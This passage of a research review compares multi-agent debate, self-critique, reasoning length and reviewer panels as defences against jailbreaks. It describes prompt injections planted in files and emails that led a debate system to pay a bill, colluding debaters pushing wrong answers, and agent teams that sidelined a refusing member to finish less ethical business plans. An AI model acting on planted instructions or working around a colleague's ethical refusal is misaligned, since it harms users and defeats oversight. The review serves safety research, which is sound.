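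Debate helped produce the lessons, but a developer could also produce lessons by collecting a single model's failures and having another model explain them. The researchers did not compare the two methods.

#### Unseen prompts

In an appendix, the researchers tested whether lessons from HarmBench help on new benchmarks. They gave Qwen the lessons as text and had it answer once, without a debate. Its error rate fell from 41.5% to 6.5% on WildJailbreak, which contains disguised requests, and from 6.2% to 1.2% on Aegis-2, a broad safety benchmark. The lessons therefore do more than help a model recognise prompts it has already failed on.

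Lessons from CoSafe worked nearly as well, giving 7.0% and 1.3%. The two benchmarks contain quite different prompts, so the lessons may act partly as a general reminder to be careful. A fixed safety instruction might have a similar effect, but this test did not include one.

The researchers also ran new debates with text memory on both benchmarks. On 200 WildJailbreak prompts, the three models in the second group had error rates of 5.3% to 27.0% in these debates, compared with 22.5% to 50.0% with self-critique. On Aegis-2, two of the three did better with debate and memory, while R1-8B did worse.

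#### False alarms

The researchers measured false alarms with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Most kinds of memory had little effect or reduced refusals. Guardrail memory raised the share of requests that Mistral answered from 73.6% to 80.6%. Combined memory lowered Mistral's share from 73.6% to 59.6% and Phi's from 80.8% to 72.8%. Some of combined memory's protection therefore comes from refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones.

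The guardrail result is reassuring but covers only the first group. The second group's filter matched far more HarmBench prompts and could easily cause more false alarms. These tests also compared models with and without memory, so they don't show whether debate itself, or a questioner who keeps raising concerns, makes models refuse harmless requests.

### Tests of extra computation

Asad and colleagues argue that debate is "not just a compute hack" and test this in several ways. In the most direct test, a self-critiquing model made extra revisions until it had used about as many tokens as a debater, and it still did worse. Its error rate stopped falling or fluctuated, and Qwen needed up to nine revisions to approach the result of a three-round debate. R1-8B corrected nothing more after its third revision.

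The equal-token test may be unable to separate the value of debating from the value of stored lessons. Whether its debaters had memory is unclear from the description, but they probably did, because self-critique easily beat debate without memory on HarmBench. In a related test with equal numbers of model calls, the debaters had memory and the self-critiquing model did not.

The other weakness is that the two methods may not have had equal token budgets. The paper gives averages of 2,104 tokens per turn for one debater and 1,351 for one self-critiquing model. A debate needs three debaters, and it is unclear whether the extra revisions matched the tokens of one debater or of all three. The researchers also found that a debate turn took slightly less time than a self-critique turn, which involves writing an answer, a critique and a new answer. But three debaters finish that quickly only if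 they run in parallel, which requires more hardware.

#### Repeated sampling

In another test, each model in the second group answered every prompt five times independently. On average, 42.7% of these answers were harmful, compared with 28.9% in Socratic debate. This difference doesn't show that debate makes better use of computation, because writing more independent answers shouldn't change the average share that are harmful. The extra answers can help only if something then chooses among them.

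All five answers were harmful for 29.7% of prompts. This is the more useful figure because a perfect selector would have released a harmful answer only to those prompts, though a real selector would make mistakes. The debate's figure was close, at 28.9%, but it includes the first round, so the final answers were probably safer.

If the five answers had failed independently, all five would have been harmful for fewer than 2% of prompts. Repeated answers from one model clearly fail on many of the same prompts, which limits what sampling can achieve. This supports the argument for having different models check one another. However, R1-8B has exactly the same three scores for three samples and for five, which is unlikely to be chance and needs correcting or explaining.

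#### A weaker questioner

GPT-4o-mini was stronger than most of the debaters, so Socratic debate might work because a safer model coaches weaker ones. To test this, the researchers replaced it with a small Llama 3 model. Error rates changed as follows from the first round to the third:

| Debater | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 34.2% | 12.9% | 9.4% |
| Qwen | 41.6% | 22.8% | 14.9% |
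| R1-8B | 66.8% | 56.9% | 57.9% |

Gemma and Qwen improved greatly with the weaker questioner, so not every model needs a strong one. But the average error rate across all three debaters and rounds was 35.3%, compared with 28.9% with GPT-4o-mini as questioner and 34.7% in peer debate with no questioner. R1-8B accounts for the difference. Its error rate at the start of this test was already well above the 44.8% it had when answering alone, so something besides the questioner may have changed. The weaker questioner also lost track of the debate in later rounds and asked generic or irrelevant questions.

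#### Larger models

The researchers also ran peer debates between three leading models of 2025. From the first round to the third, the error rate fell from 5.5% to 0.5% for Grok-4, from 28.3% to 2.5% for the full DeepSeek R1, and from 9.0% to 1.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These large improvements show that capable models' answers still get safer over a debate. But the test had no self-revision baseline, so the results don't show that the models needed each other. A capable model might correct a plainly harmful answer just by looking at it again.

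In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller benefit when they scored only the final answer. They put 100 harmful requests with jailbreaks to five copies of GPT-4o, which answered and revised once before a sixth copy wrote the reply. The debate produced 12% fewer harmful replies than a single GPT-4o, so if the single model had complied with 50 requests, the debate would have complied with 44. A difference of that size could easily be chance, and the debate needed about a dozen model calls per request.

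### Longer reasoning by one model

A developer can also use extra computation on one model by letting it reason for longer before it answers. *RedDebate* did not test this because the researchers turned reasoning off.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned under attack, without training the models against the attacks. Longer reasoning worked best when the rule was clear. In one task, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore text inside marked boundaries, where the attacker could write anything. In another, it answered questions using a web page that contained planted instructions. As reasoning time increased, attackers' success rates fell towards zero in most of these tests.

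Results on harmful requests were mixed. Longer reasoning made the models' worst answers safer against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks. It gave little protection against an adaptive attacker, a program that read descriptions of the model's responses and rewrote its prompt up to 25 times. The program needed only a few attempts to succeed at every level of reasoning. The researchers blame the scoring more than the model, because the program often removed the harmful intention from a request, leaving a general question that the model was allowed to answer, and the judge still counted the answer as a success. They may well be right, but then the test provides little evidence about whether reasoning stops real violations.

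Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had succeeded at one level also worked less often at the higher levels, with 36% succeeding when transferred to the lowest level and 19% when transferred to the highest.

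The highest level doubled the attacker's work, but at least one of 50 independent attempts would still succeed about 90% of the time, compared with 99% at the lowest level. An attacker may also be able to shorten the model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this to o1-mini and made it easier to manipulate, though a developer could watch for unusually short reasoning.

#### Smaller models and higher costs

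Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 models with public weights. They controlled how long the models reasoned, using limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They cut the reasoning off at the limit, and if a model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" so that it continued.

Longer reasoning raised QwQ-32B's resistance to prompt injection from about 35% to 75%, and its resistance to revealing secrets in its instructions from about 60% to 80%. In both tasks, the instructions stated what the model must not do, and extra reasoning gave it more opportunity to identify and apply them. Longer reasoning brought no clear gain on plain harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every limit on reasoning length, even with 160 times as many reasoning tokens.

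Qwen3-8B was also one of the debaters in *RedDebate*, where its HarmBench error rate fell from 41.3% with one answer to 28.6% in Socratic debate and 8.5% with self-critique. The nine debate answers together could contain at most 4,608 tokens. The two studies used different prompts and judges, so their results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that how a model uses extra computation matters more than how much it uses, and that explicit safety rules are an especially good use of it.

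*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that models often decide early in their reasoning whether to comply with a request, so the remaining text may mostly justify that decision. Longer reasoning may therefore do little to improve how models handle harmful requests. The study also found that current defences may make reasoning models refuse more without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

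Reasoning has a similarly small effect in newer models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, with reasoning on and off. The share of replies in which a model openly declined changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The test did not vary the length of reasoning, so a very long reasoning budget could have a different effect.

Longer reasoning can also create new risks. When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning as well as the final answer, resistance to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 points as the reasoning grew longer. A model may work out dangerous details before refusing, and anyone who can see the reasoning can read them. Hiding the reasoning from users removes most of this risk, but not if the model can use tools while it thinks. In a simulation of tool use during reasoning, the share of prompt injections that Phi-4-reasoning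 resisted fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

Training a model to reason can weaken its refusals. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary models with versions that developers had trained on a stronger model's reasoning. On a set of adversarial prompts, the safety score fell from 80% for the ordinary models to 20% for the reasoning versions. A developer who switches to a reasoning model for safety could therefore lose more safety from the training than they gain from the model's longer thinking.

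The benefit may also depend on how well the model already resists attacks. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied models that read images as well as text, and found that extra computation mainly helped those that already had some resistance. One model gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers trained its image-reading component on manipulated images. If the same is true of text, longer reasoning will help the least resistant models least.

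## When does debate make answers more harmful?

A debate can spread a harmful answer the same way it spreads a correction, because each debater reads what the others wrote and may adopt it. Earlier experiments showed signs of this. Some harmless models in Chern's study became more toxic when paired with a harmful one, and some safe answers in *RedDebate* turned unsafe. In a study of debate systems designed for problem solving, the final answers were more harmful on average than a single model's.

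### Debate systems built for problem solving

Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Amplified Vulnerabilities*, tested four published debate frameworks designed to improve problem-solving rather than safety. They ran the frameworks with four commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek) on two sets of harmful requests. They did not tamper with any debater, so all the harmful content came from ordinary models responding to the request and to each other. GPT-4o scored the harm from 1 to 5.

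When the requests were unaltered, single models' answers averaged 1.22 and the debates' final answers averaged 1.59 to 2.62, depending on the framework. The scale starts at 1, so these differences are larger than they look. If every answer scored either 1 or 5, an average of 1.22 would mean that about 5% of answers were harmful, compared with about 15% to 40% for averages of 1.59 to 2.62.

The paper's headline figures for debate are higher still because they score the most harmful message in the whole discussion. Comparing that with a single answer is unfair because more messages mean more chances of a harmful one, even if the debaters don't influence each other. The same happens with repeated attempts on one model. The final-answer score is fairer because it measures what the user receives in both cases. The most harmful message matters mainly when users can read the discussion.

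Qi and colleagues also found that 35% to 65% of the harmful content inside debates reached the final answer. The last step of a debate therefore removes a good deal of harm, but the discussion gives harmful content more chances to appear. If 65% gets through, a debate is safer than a single model only if harmful content appears less than about 1.5 times as often in debates as in single answers. If 35% gets through, the limit is about 2.9 times. The final scores suggest that all four frameworks exceeded their limits.

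Adversarially rewritten requests made the debates even more harmful. In the results table, the relative increases in harmfulness range from about 28% to 80%, depending on the framework. A 28% increase would raise a score of 2 to 2.56, and an 80% increase would raise it to 3.6. The abstract's wording, that harmfulness rose "from 28.14% to 80.34%", sounds as if it nearly tripled.

The fairer comparison still does not show what caused the rise in harmfulness, because a debate framework changes the instructions, the number of models and the length of the discussion all at once. Giving a single model the same problem-solving instructions would show how much of the rise comes from the instructions alone. GPT-4o also judged answers it had helped to write, and differences in style between debated and single-model answers may have affected its judgements.

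### Debaters that argue for wrong answers

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, made one of three debaters an adversary that argued for wrong answers to benchmark questions. Liu and colleagues report that this lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to nearly 40 percentage points across several sets of questions. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the adversary's influence depended heavily on how persuasive its model was, and explored ways to make its arguments more compelling during the debate.

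Some of the lost accuracy may have nothing to do with persuasion. Suppose three debaters vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is independently right 80% of the time. The majority is right 90% of the time. If one debater instead always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when both of the others are, so its accuracy falls to 64% even though neither of them has changed their mind.

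Debaters that argue for a wrong answer can change the final answer by persuading the other debaters or just by leaving fewer debaters to support the right one. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to count how many of the other debaters switch. Liu and colleagues did this with groups of five debaters, and a sixth model read each debate and wrote the final answer. When three of the five GPT-4o debaters colluded on the same wrong answer, 28.3% of the final answers that had been correct without the attack became wrong. When the three argued for wrong answers independently, 11.3% did. In every version of the test, at most 3.3% of the honest debaters that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one.

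That low figure may not capture cases where an adversary succeeds by making other models doubt their answer without persuading them to adopt its own. In one example, two honest debaters correctly named the film *Avatar*, and three colluding ones named a different film. After reading the colluders' arguments, one honest debater called the evidence inconclusive and the other called it ambiguous. The final model then chose the colluders' answer. In a debate about a harmful request, a refusing model that only softens its objection could have the same effect.

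Newer models resisted three colluding debaters much better than GPT-4o did. GPT-5 changed 6.9% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and GPT-6 Astra changed 3.3%. The percentages are consistent with 15 of 53 answers for GPT-4o, 4 of 58 for GPT-5 and 2 of 61 for GPT-6 Astra. The gap between the two newer models could be chance, and ordinary variation between runs might also account for a few changed answers.

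#### Planted instructions

Liu and colleagues also found that the effect of debate depended on where the attacker planted false material. In one test, they added false documents to the collections that three of the five debaters searched. The attack changed correct answers 26% less often than it did against a single model. In one published example, the two debaters with clean documents gave the right answer, and the final model gave their evidence more weight than the majority's.

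The results were worse when the planted text was in a file or email that all the debaters could read. On office tasks, debate increased the attack's effects in 11 of 12 comparisons. One task was only to update an address, but the attacker had planted an instruction to open an unrelated bill. A model working alone opened the bill but then only updated the address. When five models debated, two initially recommended paying the bill. After one round of discussion, all five did, and the system sent the money.

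The two tests differ both in where the text was planted and in the task, since one required facts and the other actions. But the results fit the earlier argument that debate needs debaters that do not all make the same errors. Two models in the first test had evidence that the attacker had not tampered with, while no model in the second did. A jailbreak sent to a debate system is like the second test because it normally reaches every debater.

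### Conformity without an adversary

Debaters can also mislead one another unintentionally. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna ran debates among ten copies of a small model on difficult mathematics and exam questions. Debaters adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. This is harmless when that answer is right, but other debaters' reasoning also unsettled up to 70% of previously correct answers. On up to 32% of questions, the final vote discarded a correct answer that at least one debater had given.

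Conformity was already high when each debater read only two others' answers. It increased when the researchers raised the temperature to make the first answers more varied. Random variation among copies of one model is therefore a poor substitute for debaters with different knowledge or training.

Some models are much better than others at leaving a wrong majority. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested models on logic puzzles in which they work out who is lying. Models that began in a correct majority nearly always kept the right answer. When they began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in only 3.6%. Group pressure only partly explains these low rates. The puzzles were probably harder, since most of the group had made the same mistake on them, and each model also had to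 give up its own first answer.

The same debates still improved accuracy overall. On puzzles with six characters, individual models solved 27% before debating and 56% afterwards. Debate can therefore raise average accuracy substantially even when models conform, as long as the group tends towards correct answers. That condition no longer holds when an attacker searches for prompts that most debaters accept.

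In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared how easily correct and incorrect minorities yield to the majority. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides on scientific and technological topics, using Irving's kind of debate. Panels of three to seven weaker models read the arguments, discussed them and chose a side.

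In panels of identical models, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than judges in a wrong minority switched to the correct one, even when the correct minority reported more confidence. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed. This supports mixing models, although none of the panel methods significantly improved the models' accuracy as a group. In many tests the researchers assigned the models their initial beliefs, and a model may abandon an assigned belief more easily than one it formed itself.

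The style of an argument can also affect the outcome. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) gave one copy of a small model the true answer to explain neutrally and told another to defend a falsehood forcefully. A third copy judged between them and sometimes chose the falsehood with high confidence. Judges made confident errors least often when arguments were limited to 90 to 120 words. These errors were more common with shorter limits and, for some models, with much longer ones.

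This test favours the falsehood by design, so it shows only that a forceful style can make a false answer win over a true one. A long, confident harmful answer may have the same advantage over a short refusal, but this is still a conjecture.

### Teams that work around a refusal

If a single model refuses, the task ends, but in a group the other models may carry on without the one that refused. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, saw this in teams cooperating on a shared task. The teams did not debate, and they were given ordinary business tasks, such as increasing a bank's lending profits, rather than jailbreaks. Each of the 12 tasks put business results in conflict with ethical behaviour.

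The researchers compared a team of Claude Opus 4.1 agents with one agent working alone. In the consulting tasks, the team's proposals scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale. When one agent refused to help, the others often stopped emailing it and finished the proposal among themselves. Human raters who did not know which system wrote each proposal also rated the team's proposals less ethical.

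Leaving out all refusals reduced the gap to 2.27 points, so refusals account for only about 22% of the original gap. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the division of labour. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering the ethics of the whole plan, whereas a single agent saw all of it. This explanation comes from reading transcripts, and it applies less to an ordinary debate, in which every model answers the complete request.

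The gap between single agents and teams depended on the model. In the consulting tasks, it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the newer Opus 4.5. In a task about recommending news articles, single agents and teams both became more cautious by the same amount with the newer model, so the gap stayed at 0.14. OpenAI's models showed a gap only in some scenarios. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that studies of this kind do not establish that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Some of the harm may therefore come from weaknesses that a single conversation rarely exposes.

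#### How the decision rule changes the result

How a system handles refusals could be enough to make the same models safer or more dangerous as a group. Suppose each of three models answers 10% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. How often the group makes each kind of error then depends on the rule for combining their answers.

| Rule | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
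|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 10% | 5% |
| Any refusal ends the discussion | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| The majority decides | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| One willing model is enough | 27.1% | 0.01% |

A team that works around refusals behaves much like the last rule. If the models all fail on the same requests, every rule gives the same result as a single model. Real groups fall in between, and discussion can then make their answers more or less harmful.

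### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because their models differed in how safe they were at the start. The single models in Qi's study averaged 1.22 on a scale from 1 to 5, so debate could lower their score by at most 0.22 but raise it by up to 3.78. The harmful Llama in Chern's study had much more room to improve. Debate could therefore have opposite effects in the two studies even if it changed answers at the same rate. For example, if it made 10% of safe answers harmful and 10% of harmful answers safe, a 5% share of harmful answers would rise to 14%, while a 60% share would fall to 58%.

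This cannot be the whole explanation, because in *RedDebate* even Grok-4, which gave few harmful answers at the start, became safer during debate. Those debates were meant to make the models examine the safety of each other's answers, whereas the frameworks in Qi's study were meant to solve the user's problem. This difference suggests that the models' roles and instructions also affect whether debate makes answers more harmful.

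In *RedDebate*, the devil-and-angel format caused the most changes from safe to unsafe answers. In the first group of models, it also corrected more answers than peer debate, with harmful answers becoming safe in 14.5% of possible transitions compared with 12.3%. A critic who objects to everything therefore changes both good and bad answers. Shen and colleagues told some agents in their teams to ignore ethics. Teams with a larger share of ordinary agents behaved more ethically, while how the agents were connected made little difference.

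The evidence on safety instructions is weaker. In Chern's study, a harmful partner raised the toxicity of the neutral Davinci model far more than that of the Llama chat model, which had safety instructions. But the two models came from different companies, and the Llama model had more safety training. Written rules greatly improved single models that criticised their own answers, so a similar instruction would plausibly help debaters. A proper test would run the same debaters on the same requests with and without the instruction.

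The safety of the weakest model matters in some debates. Chern and colleagues found that a model's toxicity changed when they changed its partner, which is fairly direct evidence that partners affect one another. The poor results with an untuned Llama in *RedDebate* are weaker evidence, because that model also ignored the others' arguments.

When all the debaters are copies of one model, none is weaker than the others, but one may still give a harmful answer by chance. If each copy independently complies with 5% of harmful requests, at least one of five copies will comply with about 23% of them. The other debaters then see that answer in their prompts. Whether it spreads depends on how readily they conform to each other's answers, which researchers have measured mostly on questions with correct answers.

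The rule for handling refusals is the least tested explanation. Shen and colleagues watched teams exclude members that refused and estimated how much refusals contributed to the gap, but they did not compare a team that could exclude such members with one that had to stop. The calculation above also does not show which rule best describes the frameworks in Qi's study. A simple first test would be to collect several models' first answers to the same requests and apply each rule to them. Researchers could then let the models discuss those answers and apply the rules again to measure how much harm the discussion itself adds.

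## Do models that only review an answer protect better than models that debate it?

Debating models can turn a safe answer into a harmful one because they write the text that the user receives. A reviewing model can only pass or block what others have written, so it can't make a safe answer harmful.

This limits the damage a reviewer can do. If the target model gives harmful answers to a share *a* of adversarial prompts, and the reviewer misses a share *m* of those answers, users receive harmful answers to

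*a* × *m*

of the prompts, which is never more than *a*. The limit no longer holds if the system asks the target to rewrite blocked answers, since a rewrite may be worse, or if the reviewer's approval can overrule another model's refusal.

A reviewer can also block harmless answers by mistake. If the target refuses a share *r* of harmless requests and the reviewer blocks a share *f* of the answers to the rest, then a share *r* + (1 − *r*)*f* of harmless requests goes unanswered. A reviewer also can't improve an answer, so someone who asks about a dangerous dose of medicine might get only a refusal, whereas a debate might produce safety advice.

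The main studies of reviewing models did not also test those models in debate, so the two approaches can only be compared indirectly.

### One model asked whether an answer is harmful

*LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) tested the simplest kind of reviewer. One model answers the prompt, and a second model, which may be a fresh copy of the first, classifies the answer as harmful or not harmful without receiving the adversarial prompt. The reviewer needs no extra training.

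The researchers collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. They gave the reviewing model the question either before or after the answer it had to judge.

| Reviewer | Writer of the answers | Harmful answers caught (question first / last) | Harmless answers blocked (question first / last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96% / 98% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
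| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96% / 98% | 42% / 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% / 100% | 80% / 38% |

Both reviewers caught nearly all the harmful answers, but Llama 2 did so partly by blocking many answers overall. When it read the question first, it even blocked an answer about how to open a spreadsheet. The two models would have seemed equally good if they had been compared only on the share of harmful answers they caught.

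The test was easy because Phute and colleagues hand-picked explicitly harmful Llama 2 answers, which a reviewer will recognise more readily than vague or partly disguised ones. The samples were also small. A reviewer that blocks none of 50 harmless answers could still wrongly block up to about 6% of harmless answers overall.

Other researchers soon got a much worse result with the same method. On GPT-3.5's answers to jailbreaks, the method lowered the attack success rate only from 55.7% to 43.6%, so it caught about one harmful answer in five.

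### A panel with divided roles

That retest comes from Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDefense*, who wanted small models to review answers more reliably. They gave the reviewer OpenAI's content policy and split the review into three steps:

1. Work out the intention behind the answer.
2. Guess which plain request could have produced it, without the jailbreak around it.
3. Decide whether the answer is acceptable.

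A single model can do all three steps in one reply. With two agents, one does the analysis and the other gives the verdict. With three agents, a separate model handles each step. A coordinator passes messages between the agents, and the system replaces the answer with a refusal if the verdict is negative.

Zeng and colleagues tested their system on 1,950 answers, five for each of 390 harmful questions. They got the answers from GPT-3.5 using a fixed attack that dictated how each answer began and banned the usual refusal phrases. This table shows the results with Llama 2 13B as the system's reviewer.

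| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 53.8% |
| Self Defense | 43.6% |
| Llama Guard, reading the answer | 29.4% |
| Safety reminder in the target's instructions | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard, reading the prompt and the answer | 21.3% |
| One reviewer doing all three steps | 9.4% |
| Three agents | 8.0% |

Most of the improvement over Self Defense came from using a single reviewer with the policy and the three steps. This cut the attack success rate by 34 points more than Self Defense did, and splitting the reviewer's work among three agents cut it by another 1.5 points.

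#### One agent or three?

Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine reviewing models and measured false alarms on 1,000 ordinary requests with safe answers.

| Reviewing model | Attack success (one agent / three) | False alarms (one agent / three) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.4% / 14.0% | 4.4% / 1.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10.9% / 3.1% | 17.2% / 37.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4% / 8.0% | 9.2% / 6.8% |
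| Llama 2 70B | 11.7% / 6.1% | 3.0% / 13.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.3% / 22.8% | 4.0% / 0.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11.6% / 12.8% | 2.2% / 0.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 13.3% / 22.3% | 37.8% / 2.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 26.0% / 26.2% | 2.9% / 0.4% |
| Vicuna 33B | 28.3% / 23.6% | 2.4% / 1.6% |

With three agents, only Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 33B both let fewer harmful answers through and blocked fewer harmless ones. Five models blocked fewer harmless answers but let more harmful ones through, and the two other Llama models did the opposite. On average, attack success rose slightly, from 14.6% to 15.4%, and false alarms fell from 9.2% to 7.1%. Dividing the work therefore mostly made models stricter or more lenient, and a developer could try to get the same effect by changing a single reviewer's instructions.

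The three-agent version also took longer, with an average of 7.0 seconds per answer compared with 2.8 for one agent.

Wit and Pang (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 agents and three jailbreak templates, including the original one. A stronger model decided which of the 1,170 answers were harmful. These are the totals for all three templates:

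| Agents | Harmful answers let through (of 521) | Harmless answers blocked (of 649) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 16 (3%) | 337 (52%) |
| Two | 147 (28%) | 73 (11%) |
| Three | 211 (40%) | 24 (4%) |

The paper's abstract says that extra agents improve resistance to jailbreaks, but its counts show that they weaken it. The confusion probably arises because Wit and Pang call harmless answers "positive", so their "false negatives" are harmless answers that the system blocked.

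The harmless answers behind the 52% false-alarm rate came from failed jailbreak attempts, and many were presumably refusals, so blocking them had little effect on ordinary users. Zeng and colleagues had found that a single GPT-3.5 agent had a false-alarm rate of 4.4% on ordinary requests.

The agents' explanations suggest why adding agents let more harmful answers through. One template made the target refuse first and then comply in a second voice, and the agents often treated the whole reply as a refusal. In other cases, an analyst described an answer about criminals' methods as educational, and the judge accepted this. Some of these answers were mild, such as a list of programming languages that malware authors use, so the stronger model may have been too strict. Still, one agent's mistaken argument can mislead the others in a panel of reviewers, as it can in a debate.

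Zeng and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added Llama Guard to the panel of Llama 2 7B agents. False alarms fell from 37.3% to 6.8%, but attack success rose from 3.1% to 11.1%. In this design, Llama Guard's output was only an input to the judge, which could then approve an answer it would otherwise have blocked. If any agent had been able to block an answer by itself, adding Llama Guard could not have let more harmful answers through.

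#### How this compares with debate

Zeng's single reviewer lowered attack success by 83% compared with the undefended model. In *RedDebate*, the best debate format without memory lowered the error rate by 35% to 46%, while self-critique with written rules lowered it by 60% to 81% on the same requests. The studies used different prompts, models and judges, and *RedDebate* also counted first-round answers, which debate cannot affect. The gap is large enough to favour review, but much of it may come from the written rules. A fair test would give the debaters the same rules.

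### A critic and a defender

Debate and review can also be combined, with models debating whether to release a finished answer. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, by Lin and colleagues, describes a system that first screens out plain refusals and cleans up the answer. A critic and a defender then argue for a limited number of rounds, and a judge gives the verdict. None of the models rewrites the answer during the debate, so a persuasive but mistaken argument can lead to the release of harmful text only if the answer already contained it.

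Lin and colleagues built the system to score safety tests and measured how well its verdicts matched human labels. Small models agreed with people more often in the system than when they judged alone, and came close to GPT-4o at a lower estimated cost. The debate and the preparatory steps each contributed to the gain. With Qwen3-14B, agreement peaked at three rounds of debate.

The researchers also released 11,100 human-labelled examples from a range of attacks and target models. A system that agrees more often with people should be a better filter, but agreement combines misses and false alarms into one figure. A developer would need to know the rate of each before using the system to protect users.

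### Trained guard models

Guard models take less compute to run than a panel because they only need to produce one short verdict. According to *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), Llama Guard 3 also identifies the rule that an unsafe prompt or answer breaks. WildGuard gives separate labels for a harmful prompt, a harmful answer and a refusal. Llama Guard 4 also accepts images. Some developers train guards for their own products, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers.

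Public guard models miss many harmful items. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. The benchmark includes hateful statements as well as dangerous requests, so these figures don't measure how often the guards miss jailbroken answers.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts and 1,000 harmless requests. It counted an attack as caught if the guard flagged either the prompt or the answer. For attacks on ChatGLM3-6B, an older model with weak safety training, Llama Guard 4 caught 72% with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and OpenAI's moderation service caught 40% with a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. Llama Guard 4 missed 28% of the attacks but rarely flagged harmless requests, so a developer could probably make it stricter without causing too many false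 alarms.

Guard models also differ in what they flag as harmful. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model flagged general explanations, such as how lock-picking works, that Llama Guard 3 passed. Llama Guard 3 in turn flagged some refusals because they named the harmful topic. Blocking a refusal does little harm in a live system, since the user gets a refusal either way, but in a safety test the flagged refusal counts as a successful attack.

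### Agent-based defences from 2026

Chang, Chu and colleagues' own system adds stored examples to the review. One agent compares each prompt with known jailbreaks and summaries of attack methods. A second agent compares the answer with earlier harmful answers. When only the second agent catches an attack, the system stores the prompt so that the first can recognise similar ones later.

The system caught 94% of attacks on ChatGLM3-6B and wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless requests. It may have done this well partly because it recognised familiar text, since its stored examples came from public jailbreak collections and the test prompts also came from public collections. It caught every attack that used certain well-known templates, but only 70% to 77% of those from PAIR, whose prompts vary much more. Checking a prompt took about 7 seconds, and checking an answer took nearly 4 more.

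The researchers also retested AutoDefense on jailbreaks that had definitely produced harmful answers. It caught 47%, compared with the 86% implied by Zeng's headline result, which came from a single attack. Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, found that AutoDefense lowered the success rate by 17% to 86% across four attacks and three target models. Gemini 3 Flash also scored about three points lower on general knowledge and mathematics tests when AutoDefense was used, perhaps because the panel blocked some harmless answers.

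After each successful attack, Hu and Hooi's system writes a rule describing the attack's form, such as a request disguised as code, and applies it to later prompts of the same form. Attack success fell to between 0.1% and 3.5%. However, the researchers sent one type of attack at a time, so a rule from the first batch covered everything that followed. Real traffic would be more mixed. The system also does more than review, because it instructs the target to refuse before it answers.

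Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) go further with *HoneyTrap*, which misleads suspected attackers with vague, useless replies to waste their time. The researchers report attack success rates 69% lower on average than with earlier defences. A false alarm could be worse in this design because an honest user may not realise the system is being unhelpful on purpose.

### How the errors of several reviewers combine

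Developers often use several reviewers and let any of them block an answer. A harmful answer then reaches the user only if every reviewer misses it. If their errors are independent, the misses multiply:

combined miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × m₃ …

A harmless answer reaches the user only if every reviewer passes it, so the false alarms build up:

combined false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃) …

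Suppose each guard misses 30% of harmful answers and blocks 2% of harmless ones.

| Guards | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers blocked |
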